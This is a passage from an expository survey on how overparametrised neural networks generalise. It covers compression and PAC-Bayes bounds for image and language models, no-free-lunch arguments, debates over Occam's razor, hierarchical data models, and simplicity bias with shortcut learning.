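If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, this bound doesn't fall to zero as n grows. With W = 1,000, even ignoring the factor d, it is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. It therefore does little to explain why ordinary networks still learn something from heavily mislabelled datasets.

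### Opposite effects of width and depth

Alexander and colleagues showed that random interpolators, found by guess and check, can fail to generalise where gradient descent succeeds. They studied the task of filling in missing entries in a table, such as film ratings, by modelling the table as a product of matrices. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as these matrices get wider, but better as the number of matrices grows.

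The table with known ratings 4, 2 and 2 shows how width can do this. If the table is a product of two random factors, each entry is a sum with as many terms as the factors are wide. Different entries are uncorrelated, and when the factors are very wide they behave like independent random numbers, so the three known ratings give no information about the fourth. Gradient descent from tiny weights still brings the missing rating close to 1, because it favours low rank.

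Depth has the opposite effect because repeated multiplication stretches one direction more than the others. For 2-by-2 factors with independent, normally distributed entries, each additional factor typically halves the second singular value relative to the first. With ten factors, the table is therefore usually close to rank 1, and the missing rating is also near 1 in most random fits.

The width result is compatible with the embedding argument. Alexander and colleagues let the width grow while the number of known entries stays fixed, and under those conditions a bound like wdWD/n eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Experiments on images give a different picture again:

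| Study | Task | Effect of width on random interpolators | Effect of depth on random interpolators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, 30 to 600 examples | Usually slightly better | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Filling in tables | Worse | Better |

No general rule about width or depth fits all three. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, gradient descent generalised better in wider networks and found wider margins in them. The random interpolators hardly changed with width, so that improvement came from the optimiser. Greater depth never helped gradient descent and often hurt it, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They expect depth to help with more examples.

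### What the optimiser adds

Architecture and random weights can account for much of a trained network's advantage over guessing. With 600 MNIST images, a random interpolator labels 75% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional and fully connected networks and found that architecture also matters a great deal when the optimiser stays the same.

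But the optimiser still matters for accuracy. Gradient descent halved the remaining errors on those 600 MNIST images and cut them by more than three-quarters on the 16 images of zeros and sevens. A theory of random interpolators alone would therefore predict much higher error than people get on these tasks, and would not explain the benefit of width that Peleg and Hein found.

Gradient descent also makes finding a fit practical. In the example with 1,000 hidden neurons, the proof allows about 4¹⁵⁰⁰ attempts at guess and check, or roughly 10⁹⁰³. The theorem guarantees that a network found this way will probably predict well, but no computer could run the search long enough to find one.

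## Can a preference for simple functions yield a guarantee?

The theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues covers networks found by guess and check. A much older kind of bound covers networks trained by any method, as long as the trained function has a short description in a code we choose before seeing the data. This bound gives each function its own limit, whereas capacity bounds set one limit for a whole family of functions and so fail when the family can fit random labels.

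### A separate allowance for each function

Suppose we can list every function a network could compute. On a real computer the list is finite, because each weight can take only finitely many values. Before seeing any data, we give each function f a prior probability P(f), and these probabilities must add up to at most 1. Wilson gives a short proof of the bound that follows.

Take a single function f, chosen without looking at the training data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent events, the chance that its true risk exceeds its training error by t or more on n examples is at most exp(−2nt²). We now choose a different t for each function, so that this chance equals δ·P(f):

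t(f) = √[(log(1/P(f)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The chance that any function on the list exceeds its own allowance is at most the sum of all the δ·P(f), which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

R(f) ≤ S(f) + t(f) for every f on the list

and this includes whichever function training returns.

Description lengths provide a convenient prior. In the imaginary code that Buzaglo and colleagues use, coin flips produce a given k-bit description with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. With P(f) = 2⁻ᵏ, the bound becomes

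R(f) ≤ S(f) + √[(k·log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network compressed to 8,000 bits has an allowance of about 0.24. If it gets 10% of the training images wrong, its true risk is at most about 34%. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained has 1.65 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take 52.8 million bits, which gives an allowance of about 19, so the bound is vacuous. The allowance is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or less than three bits per training example.

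The same calculation distinguishes real labels from random ones. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, so a function that fits them all will almost certainly need a description about that long. Its allowance is then above 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

### Why the prior must come before the data

In the earlier example of 1,024 functions that assign yes-or-no labels at random, one of them fits all ten training examples by luck. If each function has a prior probability of 1/1,024, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.70, which is above the lucky function's true risk of 0.5. If we gave the lucky function a prior probability of 1 after seeing the data, its allowance would be only 0.39, below that risk, and the guarantee would be false. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a function we picked for fitting these examples.

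The prior doesn't have to be correct, and training doesn't have to use it. As Wilson points out, a prior that favours the wrong functions only makes the bound looser. Researchers can also try many ways of compressing a network and keep the best, provided that they include their choice in the description, which adds ten bits if they choose among 1,024 settings.

### From single networks to distributions

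Neural networks are usually easier to analyse with continuous weights, but a continuous prior gives any exact setting of the weights a probability of zero, which makes the allowance infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the 1990s, avoid this by covering a distribution Q over networks. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) For each prediction, we draw a new network from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

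R(Q) ≤ S(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

where R(Q) and S(Q) are the average true risk and average training error of networks from Q. The term KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q/P) over those networks, and it measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. If Q always produces the same function f, this term is log(1/P(f)), and the bound is almost the same as the one for a list.

This makes Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument for flat minima precise. If the prior spreads each weight evenly between −1 and 1, KL(Q‖P) equals the number of bits needed to describe the weights to the required precision. A flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe, which tightens the bound on the true risk.

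### Guarantees for image networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first informative bounds of this kind for modern networks with more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They then replaced each trained weight with a normal distribution and adjusted each distribution's centre and width to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random initial weights.

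For a network with 471,000 weights, KL(Q‖P) was about 7,400 bits. The formula above would give a bound of about 24%, but Dziugaite and Roy used a version that is tighter at low error rates and got 16.1%. The randomised network was wrong on about 3% of new images, and the original on about 2%. When they trained a network on random labels, KL(Q‖P) was about 40 times as large and the bound was vacuous.

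Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression instead. They removed all but 1.5% of the weights in a version of LeNet, rounded the rest to 16 possible values, and added a little noise to the weights at each prediction. This reduced the network's effective size to 6.2 kilobytes. They also proved that overfitting limits how far a network can be compressed. On CIFAR-10, they could remove half the weights even from networks trained on random labels. Beyond that point, training accuracy fell faster when more of the labels were random.

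To shorten descriptions further, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, restricted training itself. They wrote the full list of weights as

θ = θ₀ + Aw

where θ₀ contains random starting weights, A is a fixed random table and w is a much shorter list of numbers. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and A from a seed chosen in advance, so the description needs only w, rounded to a few possible values. Their best network for MNIST took up just 0.38 kilobytes.

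The guarantees in the table hold with at least 95% confidence and use priors that do not depend on the training data.

| Study | Year | Images | Network that the bound covers | Highest possible error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 2017 | MNIST, two groups of digits | Randomised | 16.1% to 22.3% | About 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2018 | MNIST, ten digits | Compressed and randomised | 46% | 90% |
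| Zhou and colleagues | 2018 | ImageNet | Compressed and randomised | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2022 | MNIST, ten digits | Compressed | 11.6% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2022 | CIFAR-10 | Compressed | 58.2% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 2022 | ImageNet | Compressed | 93.5% | 99.9% |

These bounds show that a network close to the trained one, or a specially trained one, generalises. None of them covers an ordinary trained network, and for ImageNet they guarantee accuracy only slightly better than guessing.

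Lotfi and colleagues also report a much lower bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. For that figure, they fitted the prior to part of the training set and computed the bound on the rest. This is legitimate because the prior is still independent of the examples in the bound. However, nearly all the learning took place while they fitted the prior, so computing the bound was little more than testing a finished network on images it had not seen. They themselves argue that such a bound does not explain why the first stage of learning succeeded, so the 58.2% bound is the relevant one for judging the explanation.

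Their comparisons between datasets are more persuasive than the absolute figures. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network was more compressible than a fully connected one with the same number of weights, and had a better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional networks exploit, the fully connected network had the better bound. When they shuffled the labels, every bound rose to 100%. The bounds improved and worsened with the networks' ability to predict. Using every training image at each step instead of small batches made little difference, with CIFAR-10 bounds of 75.3% and 74.7% for the same network design.

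Yu (2025), in *Path Regularization*, bases a guarantee on the path norm instead of description length. This norm multiplies the sizes of the weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the results. In a ReLU network, scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Yu derives a bound that reproduces double descent and needs no compression. But the bound applies to networks trained with a penalty on the path norm, so it doesn't explain why networks generalise without one.

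### Guarantees for language models

Language models raise two further problems. The first is that their usual loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing a small share of random guessing into every prediction. With a 10% share, the loss for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens cannot exceed about 19 bits. The second problem is that neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as a single example.

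The bound for a compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights was 12.12 bits per token, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 4,450 tokens. This is better than guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens, which gives 15.62 bits. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits, far worse than guessing, even though its measured loss on new text was only 4.35 bits.

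A training set contains far more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a generalisation bound that counts each token as a data point, while allowing it to depend on the tokens before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could compute bounds for the LLaMA2 models after rounding each weight to two bits, without changing the original training.

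| LLaMA2 model | Bound on the loss, bits per token | Bound on the share of tokens predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the worst bound because its weights take the most bits to describe. In a rough calculation at two bits per weight, 7 billion weights take 14 billion bits, which add about 6 percentage points to the bound. A model with 70 billion weights adds about 20 points.

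These bounds cover rounded models that write good text, but they limit only the average loss on new continuations of passages already in the sample. This is narrower than true risk, which also covers new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most passages, so a model cannot do well just by remembering the ones it saw. They also compared GPT-2 with simple models that use only the frequencies of short token sequences. The best bound for those models was 10.5 bits, against 7.6 for GPT-2, so GPT-2's guarantee reflects more than common word pairs. Still, the sample has about 170 tokens for every weight in LLaMA2-7B, so its bound does little to explain why networks with more weights than examples generalise.

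Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models whose size and training data grow together in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. Their bound depends on the number of weights per token, the variance of the loss, and the extra error from rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits. The number of weights per token stays constant as models grow, while the variance and the rounding error fall, so the guaranteed gap is smaller for larger models. The guarantee again applies to rounded models. It also assumes that the data grow with the model, so it does not show that enlarging a model helps when the data stay the same.

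### Does the older theory already explain generalisation?

Wilson argues that bounds of this kind already resolve the puzzle that Zhang and colleagues raised when they asked for a formal measure by which enormous networks count as simple. Wilson's answer is compressed size. On this view, a learner can avoid overfitting without restricting its family of functions. It can use a very flexible family together with a soft preference, which makes some functions more likely without ruling any out. The flexibility keeps the training error low, and preferring compressible functions keeps the allowance small.

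Soft preferences can work as well as built-in rules. Vision transformers lack the built-in rule that makes convolutional networks treat every position in an image alike. Yet Wilson cites a 2023 study by Nate Gruver and colleagues in which trained vision transformers could respond to shifts in an image more consistently than convolutional networks.

Wilson also argues that larger networks have a stronger preference for compressible functions, so adding weights can improve both parts of the bound. The evidence for this is mixed. When Lotfi and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 849 million weights on the same data, the bound on the loss improved only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits, and the bound on the share of wrong tokens became slightly worse. The LLaMA2 bounds also worsen with size, and the 2022 paper by Lotfi and colleagues lists as a limitation that its bounds favour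 smaller models. Wilson acknowledges that why larger networks might become more compressible is an open question.

### What a certificate leaves unexplained

A compression bound gives a much weaker guarantee of accuracy than an ordinary test. With 10,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a network's true risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error, with 95% confidence. The purpose of a compression bound is therefore to explain why a network predicts well, and it does so only in part. It shows that a good fit and a short description are together enough for low true risk. But it cannot explain why training found a network with a short description, because the bound is the same whether gradient descent, guess and check or a programmer produced the network.

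The guarantee also has to carry over from the compressed network to the original. Negrea and colleagues replace a trained network with a simpler substitute in their argument, and applying that approach here would require proving that the original's true risk is close to that of its compressed version. Lotfi and colleagues leave this open. They also do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise, so a network with a vacuous bound may still make excellent predictions.

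Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a more general limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. For overparametrised models, no bound that depends only on the training data and the learned function can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every source of data.

The plain and spiked networks from the universal approximation example illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one of them produces the right answers and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3. Four random inputs all miss the spike 48% of the time, and the training data are then the same whichever network produced the answers. If the learner returns the plain network, its true risk is zero if the plain network produced the answers and about 5.6 if the spiked one did. A bound that uses only the data and the learned function must have the same value in both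 cases. To hold with 95% confidence when the spiked network produced the answers, the bound must usually be at least 5.6 on data that miss the spike. That is far too high when the plain network produced them, because the true risk is then zero.

Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm predicts well for certain sources of data, no bound can be uniformly tight for that algorithm, even if the bound also takes the algorithm into account. These theorems do not rule out a bound that is tight for photographs and loose for other data. But its designer would need a prior that suits photographs, and the proof of the bound does not supply one.

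Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects a single function's simplicity with generalisation. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the bound for a k-bit description applies to the single function that training returns. But their account of classical theory suggests a better version of the objection. They describe structural risk minimisation, which divides a large family of functions into smaller classes in advance and gives each class an allowance that grows with its capacity. The learner then picks the function with the lowest sum of training error and allowance. The description-length bound is the extreme case in which every class contains one function, so the allowance depends on where we placed the function beforehand.

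A function can have a short description in the code without being simple in the ordinary sense. We could design a code that gives a one-bit description to a function that labels a photograph "cat" whenever its number of bright pixels is odd. With 50,000 examples, the allowance for this function would be about 0.006, and the bound would still be valid. But the function would fit the photographs badly, so its high training error would make the bound high too. The theorem proves that if the code is fixed beforehand, a close fit between a large dataset and a function with a short description is unlikely to be luck. It does not prove that such a fit exists for photographs, which depends on both the photographs and the code.

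## Why should simple functions be the right ones?

A preference for simple functions helps only if simple functions fit the data, and no preference helps on every possible problem. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no targets. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose three yes-or-no inputs give eight possible cases, and a learner sees the right answers for six. Four targets agree with those answers, one for each way of answering the other two cases. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both cases right for one target, one right for two targets and neither right for the fourth, so it averages 50%. A learner that always chose the most complicated fitting function would also average 50%.

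The theorem gives every target the same weight, and almost all targets are random tables. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output in a fixed language. Fewer than one in 500,000 lists of binary labels can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If all lists were equally likely, the next label would be as likely to be 0 as 1, even after a million 1s in a row. Nobody expects real data to behave like that, so a preference for simplicity can still succeed in practice, but the theorem means that any explanation of why it succeeds has to refer to the data.

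Goldblum and colleagues argue that ordinary testing can choose the method for each problem, in reply to the common use of the theorem as a reason to design a special one. If someone tries 100 million methods and keeps the one with the lowest error rate on 20,000 held-out examples, its true error rate will be less than 3.4 percentage points above the measured rate, with 99% confidence. However, testing can find a suitable method only if there is one among those tried.

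### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of generalisation take the match between simplicity and data for granted. They begin with the classical guarantee for classes of limited capacity, which requires neither the world nor the functions in the class to be simple. With 10,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that no function in a list of 1,024 has a true risk more than 2.2 percentage points above its training error. This holds for 1,024 random tables as well as for 1,024 short formulas, provided that we fix the list before seeing the data. Conversely, the family of functions of the form sin(αx) has unlimited capacity, even though each function has only one adjustable number.

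Large networks don't meet the classical conditions, because they can fit random labels and do not give up any accuracy on the training data in return for simplicity. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the newer accounts therefore proceed in three steps:

1. Training must favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.
2. The favoured functions have small weights, vary smoothly or have short descriptions, so the preference is a preference for simplicity.
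3. Simpler functions predict better.

They find the gap in the third step, because they know of no theorem for single functions comparable to the classical theorem for classes of functions.

They also doubt that a single function has a definite degree of simplicity. Adding hours on a clock takes one instruction in a language that can compute remainders, but may take a long list of cases in a language that can't. The usual reply is that the shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But if the translator takes 20,000 bits, a function with a 1,000-bit description in one language may need 21,000 bits in the other. With 50,000 examples, this would raise the allowance in the compression bound from 8 to 38 percentage points.

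Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that "Occam's razor" here refers to a substantive assumption about which functions are good, and that the name makes this assumption look like the familiar rule that classical theory supports.

### The reply from compression bounds

Compression bounds give defenders a good reply, which Wilson had largely set out in 2025. The bounds limit the generalisation gap for a single function even if the prior is wrong, so they don't depend on the world being simple. They also don't require assuming that a network is compressible, because researchers can compress it and measure the result.

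Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this in a footnote. They accept that the bounds apply to individual functions, but point out that the bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior, and that the bounds do not explain why those functions would be compressible.

This is correct, but classical theory has the same limitation, because it does not explain why some function in a class of low capacity fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the explanation to informal knowledge of the subject. The contrast between the two theories is therefore smaller than they suggest, at least for networks that compress well. It remains large for a network that has memorised many wrong labels, because the network's description must include those labels. For compressible networks, the open question is why functions with short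 descriptions fit photographs and text.

### Three places to look for an answer

Sterkenburg and colleagues sketch three possible answers without endorsing any of them. The most general is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Even if that is right, simple laws of nature would not by themselves show that a simple function can tell cats from dogs. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but then it would be circular to explain that success by the world's simplicity.

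Another possibility is that the way people make datasets leaves simple patterns to find. For CIFAR-10, for instance, researchers chose ten classes that people can easily tell apart and reduced every picture to the same size, so the collection is far from a random sample of what a camera might record. This explanation is less convincing for language models, which train on huge amounts of text that their developers did relatively little to organise.

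The most modest of the three answers, and the easiest to test, is to establish the match separately for each kind of data. For example, Batterman and Woodward, in their essay on dataset statistics, attribute success on images to particular correlations among their parts. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a retreat because it gives up hope of a general principle.

### Structure in real data

Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence that real datasets are far from random. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but to only 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data. Much of the saving therefore came from the order of the text rather than from inefficient storage. Shuffling speech recordings increased their compressed size from 8.4 to 9.7 gigabytes.

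For prediction, the labels matter more than the inputs. A trained network can compress the labels, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only about log₂(1/p) bits to store. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 90%, each label takes 0.15 bits, compared with 3.3 bits in a plain list with ten classes. The total must also include the network and the program that runs it. In experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, the program took about 20,000 bits. If the network took 60,000 bits, 50,000 labels would need about 88,000 bits in all, compared with 166,000 for a plain list. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large savings of this kind on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried.

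In another experiment, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, learned from tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. Each column of a table became a pixel, although neighbouring columns had no spatial relationship. The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds came close to their test errors. A preference that helps with both images and tables can't depend entirely on the structure of images.

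Language models also assign higher probability to simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell roughly exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and larger models had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from human writing, but untrained versions of GPT-2 with random weights also produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones.

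This rules out the random data of the no-free-lunch theorem, but data can also be highly compressible in ways that networks cannot exploit. For example, the product of an unknown subset of a hundred inputs takes only a hundred bits to specify, but gradient descent cannot learn it in practice. A useful account must therefore identify which kinds of simple structure networks can learn.

### Learning a hierarchy from examples

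Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* using an artificial task, the random hierarchy model. Each class can be represented by any of m pairs of high-level features, much as an idea can be expressed by several synonymous phrases. Each of these features can in turn be represented by any of m pairs of lower-level features, and so on through L levels. The rules are random, except that no pair can represent two features. The network must predict the class from the lowest-level features alone.

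With eight classes, eight synonyms for everything and three levels, each input consists of eight low-level features, and there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Networks with more than L layers learned such tasks from about

C·mᴸ

examples, where C is the number of classes. In this case that is 4,096. Another level would double the length of the input and multiply the number of examples by eight, while the number of possible inputs would be squared. In smaller versions of the task, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, which is the curse of dimensionality again.

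The formula comes from comparing signal with noise. Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, whereas pairs that stand for different features usually don't, because the rules are random. A learner can therefore recognise synonyms by counting how often each pair occurs with each class. If every level has v possible features, the relative differences between these frequencies are about √(v/mᴸ⁻¹). With P training examples, the random error in the counts is about √(Cmv/P). The two are equal when P = C·mᴸ. At about this number of examples, the networks' hidden layers also stopped responding when one synonym was swapped for another, which suggests that they had learned to treat synonyms alike.

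Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing rules that made every pair equally common in every class. The rules were still hierarchical, and the convolutional networks had the right structure for them, but the networks' predictions were close to random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchy of simple parts is therefore not enough unless each part is also individually related to the answer, so that a learner can discover it before it has learned the whole rule.

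High-dimensional problems are usually made easier by assuming that the target is smooth or that the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. Neither assumption is made here, and the target isn't smooth, since changing one input feature can change the class. Deep networks had to learn new features, because those that stayed close to a fixed kernel needed exponentially many examples.

It is less clear how closely photographs resemble this model. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that a dataset like CIFAR-10, with ten classes and assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, should take between about 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn, comparable to the number modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 500,000 examples.

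### Do networks search for short programs?

Some researchers propose a more ambitious account, in which deep learning works because training searches for short programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from simple steps, each of which uses only a few inputs or earlier results. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of this search, in which a learner considers every program that could have produced the data and weights each k-bit program by 2⁻ᵏ. No computer can do this exactly, and known approximations take exponential time. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar solutions with much less computation.

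The best evidence comes from networks that people have reverse-engineered. The transformer that learned modular addition by combining rotations replaced a memorised table with a compact procedure. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image network recognises cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which it builds from detectors for simpler shapes. The network uses the same edge detectors for many objects, much as a program reuses a subroutine. Less direct evidence comes from networks with different architectures that learned the same task. A linear transformation can often convert one network's internal representations into another's, as one might expect if only a few good solutions exist.

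These cases show that networks can learn procedures made of reusable parts, but not that they usually do. Researchers have fully worked out very few networks, most of them small. Supporters reply that the right tools may be missing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a similar point in 2017, when they applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running Atari games and failed to discover how it worked, even though it was certainly running programs. Their result is a fair warning against concluding too much from a failure to find a program. But if such failures don't count against the hypothesis, it is hard to test.

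The hypothesis also has two theoretical problems. The first is how to define which program a network contains. Weights vary continuously but programs are discrete, so we can gradually change a network that runs one program into a network that runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. We can't identify the program from inputs and outputs alone, because a memorised table and a calculation by rotations can give identical answers.

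The other problem is to explain how gradient descent finds short programs, since it follows the local slope of the loss, and the loss contains no term for program length. Supporters suspect that the way weights determine functions creates easy paths from short programs to slightly longer ones, but this is speculative. Until someone solves the first problem, "short" has no definite meaning for the programs inside a network, so the objection about the choice of language applies here too. Even a complete solution would only describe what kind of structure training favours, without explaining why the data contain it.

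### Simple rules that stop working

A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to the wrong rule. A classifier that has to tell white swans from bears could do well by using only colour, but it would fail on polar bears. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reviewed many failures of this kind, which they called shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change.

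Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure this preference. In one, each example had 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes, but each of the other numbers required four thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands. The trained networks used only the first number. When the researchers shuffled it among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, but shuffling all the others made no difference.

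The same happened when every training image paired a handwritten zero with a car or a handwritten one with a truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Two common ways to make predictions more reliable are averaging several networks and training on adversarial examples, but neither solved the problem.

The standard definition of generalisation does not cover this failure. As long as zeros always appear with cars, a network that reads only the digit has a very low true risk. It also has a short description, so a compression bound could correctly guarantee good predictions. The guarantee no longer holds when new images come from a source without this pairing of digits and vehicles.

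The preference can also raise the true risk. In another version of the 50-number dataset, Shah and colleagues made the first number uninformative for 10% of examples, which limits any rule based on it alone to 95% accuracy. A rule using the other numbers could still reach 100%, but the networks continued to rely on the first one.

These datasets are artificial, and the choice between features in them is unusually clear-cut. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to say exactly what a feature is. They give a rigorous definition and show the bias in networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that the preference can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because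 one group's examples may be more complex for the network than another's.

### Tasks that suit a weaker preference

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the strength of the preference for simple functions by replacing the ReLU with an activation function defined by its height at about 50 points. They adjusted these heights to improve predictions on held-out examples, restarting the network from new random weights each time so that the activation function had to work for more than one training run. To measure the complexity of a trained network, they added up all the changes in its output along straight lines between training examples.

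For classifying images, the new activation functions were barely better than the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. But when the networks had to output the digit in an image as a number, instead of choosing among ten classes, ReLU networks did much worse than those with the new activation functions, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

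Results were similar on tables of data. On 16 datasets, ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, which divide the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. The new activation functions closed the gap. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks tend to smooth over the abrupt changes that tables often contain, for example between one day of the week and the next. The best level of complexity varied, and on some datasets simple functions were best. These results are compatible with the success of convolutional networks on tables in the work by Goldblum and colleagues, because a general preference for simplicity can be much better than none and still be too strong for a particular dataset.

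Teney and colleagues also used images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the picture predicted the label. A different activation function made the network use the pictures more, but with enough training it again relied mainly on the digits. To find that function, the researchers needed held-out examples in which only the picture predicted the label, so they had to know beforehand which feature the network should use.

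The largest gains were on arithmetic. With a new activation function, networks learned modular addition about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the long delay before generalisation almost disappeared. One function trained on 22 such tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU. The networks were small and fully connected, so the gains may not carry over to larger architectures.

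The new functions for modular addition looked like sine waves. By Teney's measure, they favour more complex functions, because the output goes up and down many times. But modular addition is a very short rule in a language that includes rotations, and a sine wave makes that rule easier to express. The improvement may therefore come from a preference for a different kind of simplicity rather than a weaker preference for simplicity overall.
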